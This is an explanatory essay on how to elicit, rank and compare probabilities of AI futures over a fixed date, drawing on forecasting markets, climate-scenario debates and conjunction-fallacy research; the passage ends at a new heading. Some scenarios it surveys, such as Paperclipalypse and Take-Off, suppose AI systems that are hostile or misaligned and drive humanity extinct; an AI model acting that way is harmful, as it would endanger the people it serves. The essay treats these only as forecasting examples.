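# How to elicit and compare the probabilities of AI scenarios over a fixed horizon

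## What does a probability-ranking exercise ask people to do?

In a probability-ranking exercise, people read a short list of scenarios, all set at the same date, and rank them from most to least likely. They often give each one a percentage too. A scenario describes one way the world could be at that date, and it usually combines several claims. Researchers, think tanks and forecasting websites have run these exercises on the future of AI, partly because the technology is too new for anyone to count past cases, so forecasts rely heavily on the judgment of informed people.

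One such list dates from April 2023, when the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sketched these futures:

- **AI-Fizzle.** Progress runs out of steam fairly soon, and AI ends up rather like nuclear power: useful, but far short of what people once hoped.
- **Futurama.** AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, stays a tool in human hands, and on the whole does people a great deal of good.
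- **AI-Dystopia.** The technology is much the same as in Futurama, but surveillance spreads, jobs vanish and a tiny elite grows rich.
- **Singularia.** AIs improve themselves without human help until they resemble an alien civilization, and they treat people as benevolent gods would.
- **Paperclipalypse.** The AIs are just as powerful, but hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. (The name alludes to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.)

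Up to three questions separate the five scenarios. The first is whether AI fizzles. If it does, no further questions are needed. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilization carries on in a form we would recognize. A yes leads to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and a no leads to Singularia or Paperclipalypse. The third question, on either branch, is whether the result is good or bad for people. The two men drew this up as a decision tree, and Aaronson showed it again the following year in his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*.

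They wanted to make assumptions explicit, and warned that they had picked extreme cases and had not tried to cover everything. They did not assign a probability to any of the worlds, but other people soon did.

### The parts of an exercise

To turn an essay like this into an exercise, organizers need to choose a list of scenarios, a date, a group of respondents, a format for their answers, and a rule for deciding afterwards which scenario came true. The date is the horizon, when someone will compare the scenarios with what has happened.

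On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses the five worlds unchanged and sets the horizon at 1 January 2050. Anyone who joins the site can respond. Forecasters enter a percentage for each world, and a running total shows how much of their 100% is left. At one count there were 245 forecasters, and the world called Futurama led with a bit under a third of the probability.

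Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* has the same five worlds but is a prediction market, where people trade shares for play money and the price of a share serves as a probability. Its horizon is 2150, and the opinion of Manifold's moderators in that year will decide the result. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, in which a panel's verdict settles the question because no single measured fact could. In an older Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, the creator will pick the closest world if none applies, using the market's own probabilities as a guide. The creator concedes that this makes it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

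Under the closest-option rule, 30% on Futurama means a 30% chance that Futurama will be the closest of the five options, which is a weaker claim than a 30% chance that its description will fit. One trader on the newer market asked whether a world war that stopped AI research would count as AI-Fizzle, and another thought it would be "a very technical form" of it. Until someone settles this, two people who expect the same future can still give different probabilities.

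The results can also depend on who answers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts about AI and world order in 2035. Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR emailed its own members and those of partner institutes abroad, and collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Among those who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. When asked whether a few actors or many would be able to build the most advanced AI, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected a few, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. A younger panel might well have produced a different headline result, and Brandt and Segal say they did not aim for a representative sample.

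### What a percentage means here

The percentages in these exercises are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that express how strongly a person believes something will happen. They can't be found by counting how often a scenario such as Futurama occurs, because the years to 2050 will happen only once.

That sounds vague, and the usual way to make it precise is through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic version, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An invented respondent, Nadia, puts 40% on Futurama at 2050. Her fair price is therefore 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Futurama fits the world on that date. She would buy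 the ticket at 35 cents and sell it at 45.

The betting picture also shows why the percentages should add up to 100. Suppose Nadia prices a ticket on every scenario in a complete list, and her prices add up to $1.10. An acquaintance can sell her the whole set. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets a dollar back and loses ten cents whichever scenario happens. If her prices add up to 90 cents, the acquaintance buys the set from her instead, and she still loses ten cents. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if they don't allow a Dutch book.

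All this depends on exactly one ticket paying out, so the scenarios must be *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no more than one can fit, and *exhaustive*, meaning that at least one must. Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds exclude one another because they correspond to rival mathematical conjectures about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Aaronson and Barak point out that their AI worlds can overlap, since some people might call a given future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. The world could also end up as a mixture, or as something they never described. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson answered that it probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks of life as a cyborg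 as heaven, hell or neither.

Adding a catch-all option such as "none of these" makes the list exhaustive, but only tighter descriptions can stop the scenarios from overlapping.

Defining probability through betting also has limits. A person may have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Some bets are also worthless to the winner. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, and a bet on Paperclipalypse has the same defect. The standard fix is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would bet. But a bet on an event that nobody could ever verify still can't reveal anyone's probability, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* acknowledge. This is another reason to want a usable deciding rule.

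### Why everyone needs the same date

Ranking scenarios by likelihood means little without a horizon. A simpler list might have three scenarios: AI has changed little, AI has changed the world for the better, and AI has changed it for the worse. A forecaster at the end of 2026 might think that a great change has a 4% chance of beginning in any given year if it hasn't already begun, and that such a change would have a 60% chance of being for the better.

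The chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a great change is then 0.96⁴, or about 85%. "Better" gets 9% and "worse" gets 6%. For the end of 2100, 74 years out, the chance of no great change is 0.96⁷⁴, or about 5%, while "better" gets 57% and "worse" gets 38%. So "little change" ranks first for 2030 and last for 2100, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. Two people who assume different dates without saying so could therefore disagree about the ranking while agreeing about the future.

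Scenarios can also follow one another. Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity might shift from one of their worlds to another, so AI-Dystopia could be the right answer for 2040 and Futurama for 2070. For the same reason nobody should set the Metaculus percentages beside the Manifold ones as if they answered one question. A century lies between the two horizons. (The author of the Manifold market chose the later date because 2050 seemed "plausibly too early" for a correct verdict.)

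A fixed date also lets a researcher repeat the question later and compare the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that judged, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, how likely AI was to have reached various levels of impact by 2040. The panelists' expectations rose, and because the target year was the same both times, a later deadline can't explain the rise.

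An exercise can instead ask in what year something will happen. People answer this differently, even for a single milestone, where the two kinds of question should agree. Someone who sees a 50% chance of the milestone by 2060 should name 2060 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked, among other things, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, typically 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Others gave the years at which they would reach fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second.

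That gap doesn't show which group was nearer the truth, and fixing the date doesn't rid the answers of bias. A fixed date is useful because it lets people compare rival scenarios directly. Suppose someone expects mass unemployment around 2045 and a cure for most cancers around 2040. We can't tell from those two years which kind of world that person thinks is most likely in 2050, since both things may have happened by then, along with much else. And a scenario like the world of Futurama hardly has an arrival date.

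Some well-known questions call for percentages but specify no time horizon. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines would at some point reach the level just described, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to extremely bad. A respondent who expects fifty terrible years followed by a golden age has to decide what period "the long run" covers before answering.

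### Four forms of answer

Here are Nadia's beliefs about 2050, with a catch-all added to the five worlds, as they would look in each of the common forms.

| Form of answer | What Nadia writes |
|---|---|
| A percentage for each scenario | Futurama 40, AI-Dystopia 25, AI-Fizzle 15, Singularia 8, Paperclipalypse 7, none of these 5 |
| An order only | Futurama, AI-Dystopia, AI-Fizzle, Singularia, Paperclipalypse, none of these |
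| A judgment on each pair | Futurama over AI-Dystopia, 1.6 times as likely; Singularia over Paperclipalypse, but barely; and so on through 15 pairs |
| The single likeliest | Futurama |

The other three answers can be derived from the percentages, which take the most work to give. According to *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, asking for the likelihood of every possibility yields the most information, but it takes time and assumes the expert is comfortable with probability distributions. Judging scenarios in pairs breaks the work into small steps, but the number of pairs grows quickly as the list gets longer.

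The single choice is the easiest answer to give and the easiest to misread. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire behind the survey of foreign-policy experts, has several items of this type, including one on the most likely line-up of leading AI powers by 2035, with "Other" as a catch-all. Nadia's answer in this form is "Futurama", which a reader could easily take to mean that she expects it to happen, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that it won't.

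Ranking events by probability falls between these extremes, and much of its appeal is speed. Jaspersen and Montibeller (2015), in *Probability elicitation under severe time pressure*, designed a ranking method for experts who must repeatedly assess many events, and applied it to a British government exercise that prioritized threats to animal health. They also chose ranking because even experts who are good with numbers sometimes refuse to give precise probabilities when hard evidence is thin, the threat is new or the subject is politically charged. All three conditions can apply to AI scenarios, and a person who won't give a figure such as "7%" may still be willing to say that one scenario is less likely than another.

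Comparing people's orders also shows where they disagree. Suppose Nadia's colleague Omar ranks AI-Dystopia above Futurama and Paperclipalypse above Singularia, but otherwise agrees with her. Their orders show a disagreement about whether the technology will turn out well, but not about how far it will go, so they can start by discussing the first question. A commenter on Aaronson and Barak's post suspected that much of the argument over AI risk lacks even this common ground, because one camp worries about whether we will get Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other about whether we will get Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

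Rankings don't always concern likelihood. The CFR questionnaire also has respondents rank four AI futures from the most to the least stabilizing for the world, with the last being the most destabilizing. Someone could rank a future as the most stabilizing and think it has no chance of happening. Ratings of concern are even harder to interpret. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, but the survey team could not tell whether respondents found it especially likely, especially harmful, or both.

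An order of likelihood doesn't show how much more likely one scenario is than the next. A third colleague, Ines, might give Futurama 90%, AI-Dystopia 4%, AI-Fizzle 3%, Singularia 1.5%, Paperclipalypse 1% and the catch-all 0.5%. Her order is the same as Nadia's, but Ines is close to certain of Futurama, while Nadia would bet against it at even odds. Nadia also thinks human extinction is seven times as likely as Ines does.

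Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018) suggest a compromise in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*. Respondents rank the events and then mark each step down the list as "equally probable", "slightly more probable", "more probable" or "much more probable". In their worked example, a software team has to choose between rewriting a system in the programming language C and looking for a better version of Prolog, the language it already uses. The team ranks the possible results by probability and by value. Staying with Prolog comes out ahead when Danielson and colleagues convert only the rankings into numbers, but the rewrite does once the team adds the size of each step.

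## Should scenarios of the future be given probabilities at all?

Every answer format described so far assumes that people should say how likely each scenario is. Many professional scenario writers disagree and deliberately leave likelihoods out. Climate researchers debated this in the early 2000s, and today's arguments about AI scenarios mostly repeat theirs.

### The quarrel over emission scenarios

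In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. A team wrote four storylines about population, wealth and technology, and six modelling groups turned them into numbers. In A1, for instance, growth is very fast and poor regions catch up with rich ones. B1 is just as globalized, but with a shift to services and clean technology and more emphasis on equity. The summary of the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) assigns no probabilities and describes the main groups of scenarios as "equally sound".

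The IPCC scenario team gave some of its reasons for not assigning probabilities in the *Summary and Conclusions* at the end of the full report. Different combinations of population, growth and technology can lead to the same emissions, and any scenario has subjective elements. The team wrote that it had no collective view on which scenarios were more likely, though individuals and interest groups who saw the drafts clearly did. The IPCC had also instructed the team to leave out any new policy aimed at climate change, so a probability for A1 would have been conditional on governments adopting no such policy.

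The team still made judgments about likelihood. It left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as outliers. It also said that the scenarios picked to illustrate each storyline were no more or less likely than the others, which, taken literally, is itself a judgment of likelihood.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001 and kept objecting for years. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argued that a politician who must weigh global warming against housing or health research needs odds as well as consequences. If scientists won't supply the odds, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think. He gave the example of a ten-kilometre asteroid, which could cause mass extinction. Preventing an impact isn't anyone's first concern, because the odds are about one in 100 million per year. The comparison makes a good case that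 odds matter for setting priorities, but it helps less with estimating them for emissions, because we can count past asteroid impacts but have only one industrial civilization to study.

Schneider also asked his audiences whether B1 was more probable than A1FI, the fossil-fuel version of A1. Among thousands of raised hands, he counted no more than half a dozen for B1. This was a crude ranking of two scenarios. He presented the choice as one between egalitarian sharing and personal gain, and everyone could see how their neighbours voted. But it's hard to believe that better conditions would have produced an even split.

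Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped develop the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They also had a deeper argument, which van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) set out in their review of the debate, *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*: social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, so probabilities that work for the atmosphere may not work for human behaviour. For example, people react to forecasts. A frightening emissions forecast may lead governments to cut emissions, whereas predicting a comet's orbit does not change it. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered such reactions largely intractable for forecasters.

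Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure. His answer addresses the complaint that the numbers would be subjective, but not the complaint about reactions. Asking for probabilities under a stated policy ("if governments adopt no new climate measures") is only a partial remedy, because it leaves open what governments will do.

Fifteen days after that reply, *Science* published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, in which the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper did what Schneider had feared. The IPCC had projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100 without saying which parts of that range were more likely. Wigley and Raper quoted the scenario team's statement that no scenario was the most likely one, and "therefore" gave 35 scenarios equal weight. They combined these with 25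 values for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other unknowns, which took 109,375 model runs. They estimated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

Those figures depend partly on weights that nobody had judged to be right. Wigley and Raper said that the assumption needed more investigation, and Webster et al. (2003) pointed out that the IPCC had never meant the scenarios to be treated as equally likely. Schneider had expected politicians to guess the probabilities, but two specialists did so within months.

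### Why "equally likely" depends on the list

According to *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), researchers who use such scenarios have three options: refuse to assign probabilities, assign equal ones, or ask experts for explicit judgments.

The second option rests on the *principle of insufficient reason*, which goes back to Bernoulli and Laplace. Under this principle, you treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. This works well for a die because its six faces are physically alike and there is only one sensible way to list them. There is no similarly natural way to divide the future into scenarios.

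In the previous section's three scenarios, AI has changed little, changed the world for the better, or changed it for the worse. If they are given equal probabilities, each gets one third. If an organizer then decides that "worse" is too broad and splits it into "worse, with people still in charge" and "worse, with AI in charge", there are four scenarios and each gets a quarter. The split adds no information about AI, but it raises the probability of a bad outcome from 33% to 50% and lowers that of a good one from 33% to 25%.

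The IPCC's scenarios have the same problem. A1 is one of four storylines, so equal shares would give it a probability of 1/4. But the summary divides A1 by energy source into three of the six scenario groups, which would give it 1/2. The full report splits the fossil-fuel group again, into coal and oil-and-gas, so A1 has four of the seven groups, which would give it 4/7. The writers warned users that how often a result appears among the scenarios doesn't represent its likelihood.

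A more careful version of the principle is the method of *maximum entropy*. An analyst writes down what is known about a quantity, such as its limits or its average, and picks the most spread-out set of probabilities that fits. With nothing known about a finite list, this again gives equal shares, so any differences in probability come from the added facts. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, applied the method to climate policy because the standard climate scenarios still generally come without probabilities, a quarter of a century after the quarrel in *Nature*. They set limits according to what is technologically and fiscally feasible, and adjusted the average to reflect how far governments usually fall short of what economists recommend. They put the median warming by 2100 at 2.8 to 2.9°C, with a 35–40%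 chance of more than 3°C.

The third option, explicit judgment, at least makes someone responsible for the weights. When Ho and colleagues asked climate experts to compare ranges of emissions, the experts clearly didn't consider the ranges equally likely, though they disagreed widely with one another. Critics of this option say that deep uncertainty makes such numbers meaningless, and that the numbers distract people from the full range of possibilities. The second objection is more serious for some uses of scenarios than for others.

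### Scenarios as practice for surprises

Businesses took up scenarios to change how managers think, a purpose that hardly involves prediction. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell gave the oil company's managers stories about the oil market, including one in which the producing countries restricted supply and prices shot up. The oil crisis of 1973 followed soon after. In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack explained that the hard part had been changing the managers' picture of how their world worked. On this view a percentage can get in the way, since a manager who sees "10%" beside a story may stop reading it. But the Shell case is famous largely because the story came true, and we can't learn from it how often such stories have prepared a company for the wrong thing.

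*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) gave this approach a more formal basis. It defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. The usual procedure is to estimate probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Under deep uncertainty, the paper proposes starting with the policy instead. Analysts use a computer to simulate the policy in thousands of possible futures and separate the futures where it does well from those where it does badly. They then look for cheap ways to protect against the bad ones. The paper calls a policy *robust* if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

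Lempert and colleagues bring probabilities back at the end of their analysis, to show how likely someone would have to consider severe climate damage before it made sense to abandon the robust policy for another. A minister can often say whether a probability is above or below such a threshold without being able to give a figure for the probability itself. Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is subjective too, because someone has to choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to test. They also think the usual procedure is probably better where science sets firm limits to the problem or where there are few ways to hedge.

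Two recent sets of AI scenarios follow this tradition. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, meant for testing government policies:

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Little disruption, limited adoption |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable disruption, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Labour markets adapt and the economy booms |
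| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job displacement, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Strong growth, but misaligned systems pose severe risks |

The office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the work. It describes the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and calculating probabilities won't resolve the uncertainty. It adds that the real future will contain elements of each scenario. The scenarios therefore aren't mutually exclusive, which is a serious obstacle to assigning them percentages. Like the IPCC's team, the office assumes no policy response, in this case from the British government.

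Nevertheless, its key findings contain many forecasts. The office says AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. It also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which a reader could reasonably count against Open Frontier, the scenario in which AI is most widely distributed. If the reader gave every possibility an equal probability instead, the result would again depend on how the possibilities are listed. Take-Off gets 20% as one of five scenarios, but 33% as one of three rates of progress. Equal probabilities would also be an odd choice because the office reused the method behind the original set, for which experts voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative.

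The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility, and the decisions that could lead to it, without being told which was more probable. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. They removed the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. Calling a combination implausible already assigns it a low probability, if only a rough one. The researchers also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to prepare a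 government for trouble, but it means that the share of bad futures on the list is not an estimate of the chance of a bad future.

### Joining stories to forecasts

In a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, the strategy researcher J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, proposed combining the two traditions. Planners would first write scenarios to work out which uncertainties matter. They would then identify possible early signs that the world was moving toward one scenario or another, and have forecasters estimate how likely each sign was to appear.

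Suppose a certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 if the world is heading for Take-Off, but only a 20% chance if it is heading for Slow Burn. If the sign appears, the odds of Take-Off against Slow Burn triple. The new odds still depend on the starting odds. For example, odds of 1 to 10 become 3 to 10, which still favours Slow Burn. So the method can show in which direction to revise a probability, but it can't supply the starting probability.

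Metaculus tried something similar for AI in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the first of several planned workshops, the organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI takes off and how far laboratories and countries cooperate. Experts listed developments that could push the world toward each scenario, ranked them, and matched the top twenty or so with possible policies. Over two days, about 20 experts and professional forecasters then put probabilities on questions drawn from this list. For example, they put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 at either 51% or 68%, depending on policy toward computer hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

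The workshop also produced more detailed stories, parts of which no longer match events. In one, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads to an international pause in AI development. China stays at least five years behind throughout. By 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing China as the leader in openly available models and America's lead as contested. One failed detail doesn't refute the scenario, because the pause could still come about in some other way. But a forecast question about China's lag would have shown planners early on that this route to a pause was becoming less likely.

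Van Vuuren and colleagues assigned probabilities to quantities such as economic growth within each storyline, but not to the storylines themselves, so readers still had to decide which storyline to believe. They chose this method because it is easier to say how fast the economy will grow if globalization continues than whether globalization will continue. Using 750 runs of an energy model, they found that total emissions over the century could range from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy.

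Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional questions for AI too, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND that language models largely drafted under their direction. A 20% chance of an event is little help to officials who want to know whether their decision would change that chance. They also note that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. But planners can't prepare for everything, so they must rely on some sense of what is too unlikely to prepare for.

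### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Some critics object to giving scenarios probabilities at all. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the chances are known, from *uncertainty*, where they can't be measured. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A one-off business decision has no such group of similar cases from which to estimate the chances. Economists now call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and the future of AI seems a clear example.

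In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no similar past cases on which to base an estimate, and no theory of AI comparable to the laws of motion, which let astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no good way to test anyone's skill at judging such rare events. They worried that governments would use the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, and favoured policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones, which is close to what Lempert and colleagues mean by robustness.

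The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose that a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if AI displaced many workers by 2030, but nothing otherwise. On average it pays for itself if the chance of mass displacement is above 10%. A government that turns it down on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a number. If governments are making this judgment anyway, it seems better to state it openly so that others can challenge it.

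The reply is right, but a refusal shows only that the government acted as if the chance were below 10%. The government might have put the chance at 9% or 0.1%, or never have thought about it, and the implied figure isn't a good estimate just because a policy implies it. Smith and Stern (2011) add that policymakers can act rationally on climate change without such figures, by managing risks, although they can't then calculate an expected benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept that every policy implies something about probability and still object to a minister who quotes 5% as if someone had measured it.

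*Imprecise probability* is a middle position between giving a single number and giving none. A person states a range, or more generally a set of probability assignments that all seem reasonable. In betting terms, Nadia might buy a ticket on Futurama at up to 30 cents, sell one at 50 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. Her probability then runs from 30% to 50%. Her ranges are safe from a Dutch book as long as at least one set of ordinary probabilities, adding up to 100%, fits inside all of them. The width of a range can also show how much she knows, which is lost in a single figure, since she might say 50% both for a coin she has tossed a thousand times and for a question she has never considered.

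Ranges of probabilities don't always settle what to do. If an official puts the chance of mass displacement between 12% and 30%, the retraining programme is worthwhile at every point in the range. If the range is 5% to 30%, the programme is worthwhile at 30% but not at 5%, and the official needs another rule, such as preparing for the worse case. Critics also doubt that someone who can't choose between 9% and 11% can say that the range starts at exactly 5%.

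Ranges can also leave a ranking incomplete. Suppose Nadia gives Futurama 30% to 50%, AI-Dystopia 15% to 35%, and Paperclipalypse 1% to 10%. Futurama ranks above Paperclipalypse. But if she finds it just as reasonable to put Futurama at 45% and AI-Dystopia at 20% as to put them at 31% and 34%, she has no settled order for those two. That isn't the same as thinking them equally likely, so an exercise that allows for imprecise beliefs needs to let people leave two scenarios unranked as well as mark a tie.

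## How do the choice and wording of scenarios change the answers?

People who are willing to rank scenarios can still break the rules of probability without noticing. The best-known error of this kind is the *conjunction fallacy*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated with a ranking task in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

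The second statement can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Yet 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the feminist bank teller higher. So did 90% of graduate students who knew the basics of probability, and 85% of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rank by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better while making it less probable.

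Knowing the subject didn't help. When practising doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91% put the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone.

Forecasters can also judge a scenario more likely when it includes an extra event. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47% that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations, more than three times as high even though both events had to happen. Relations could have broken down for many reasons, but the first group had to think of them, while the second group's question supplied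 one.

No individual forecaster was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Respondents in an AI exercise are in much the same position if the scenarios on their list exclude one another. None of those scenarios is part of another, so no ranking can break the conjunction rule. Detail can still push a scenario up the list, and checking that the percentages add up to 100 won't reveal this.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that adding a motive to a scenario can make people rank it as more likely. They described an invented businessman, Mr. P., who was under police investigation, and asked 171 students to rank a list of possible findings by probability. Half of the students saw the statement "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For the other half, the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Only 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr.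 P. was a drug addict when no motive was given, but 50% did when it was. The added motive rules out killings in revenge or self-defence, so it should not have raised the statement's rank.

AI scenarios are full of such motives and causes. The Metaculus workshop's story of a pause in AI development caused by a blackmail scandal can't be more probable than a pause for any reason, and is surely much less probable. Similarly, if a story has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. But a reader who finds every step convincing may well think the story is likely.

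Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities through stories favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, it is easy to tell a story in which a careful plan succeeds, but failure may be just as probable because any of dozens of mishaps could cause it. An organizer who wants vivid scenarios can keep the stories as background reading and ask for probabilities of the outcomes alone.

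### What respondents take "probable" to mean

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic of this research, argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, focused on the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible or credible. Listeners generally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. But if "probable" has its mathematical sense, the description of Linda doesn't help compare the two statements, because the conjunction rule already gives the answer. So a listener may think the question is which statement makes more sense given the description.

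Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich rank statements about Linda and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. The students offered 39 paraphrases, of which only seven were mathematical. The most common was "possibility". In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose. Of these students, 59% then broke the rule, against 88% of those who went straight to the ranking. Among students who thought aloud, 27% broke the rule after rating typicality and 82% did so without rating it. In a third study, 20 participants estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement, and none broke the rule.

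Misunderstanding can't account for everything, though. Tversky and Kahneman also offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students chose a sequence, and won $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. Among those who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it has a larger share of green and so looks more like the die. The question didn't use the word "probable", and neither option joined two events with "and". (The word "and" has its own dispute: Tentori and Crupi (2011) reject the argument that people who break the rule are reasonably taking it in a different sense from the logician's.)

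Asking about numbers of people doesn't fully prevent conjunction errors either. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes a 1996 experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked about 1,000 women like Linda. Among students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were higher. The two sides later ran a joint study, refereed by the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports that the frequency wording did not remove the effect by itself. The effect disappeared under some phrasings once they had also removed the unrelated statements from the list.

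Organizers should take Gigerenzer's point seriously whether or not it explains the whole effect. Some people may rank AI scenarios by how believable each story sounds and others by probability, but both will give the same kind of answer. The instructions should therefore say what "likely" means, for example by describing the bet that a percentage stands for. The form of the answer also matters. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite studies with 460 participants in which violations of the conjunction rule in the Linda problem were about 30 percentage points more common when people ranked the statements than when they estimated probabilities. Ranking is quick, but it seems to make it easier to rely on a general impression.

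### Why separate judgments add up to more than 100%

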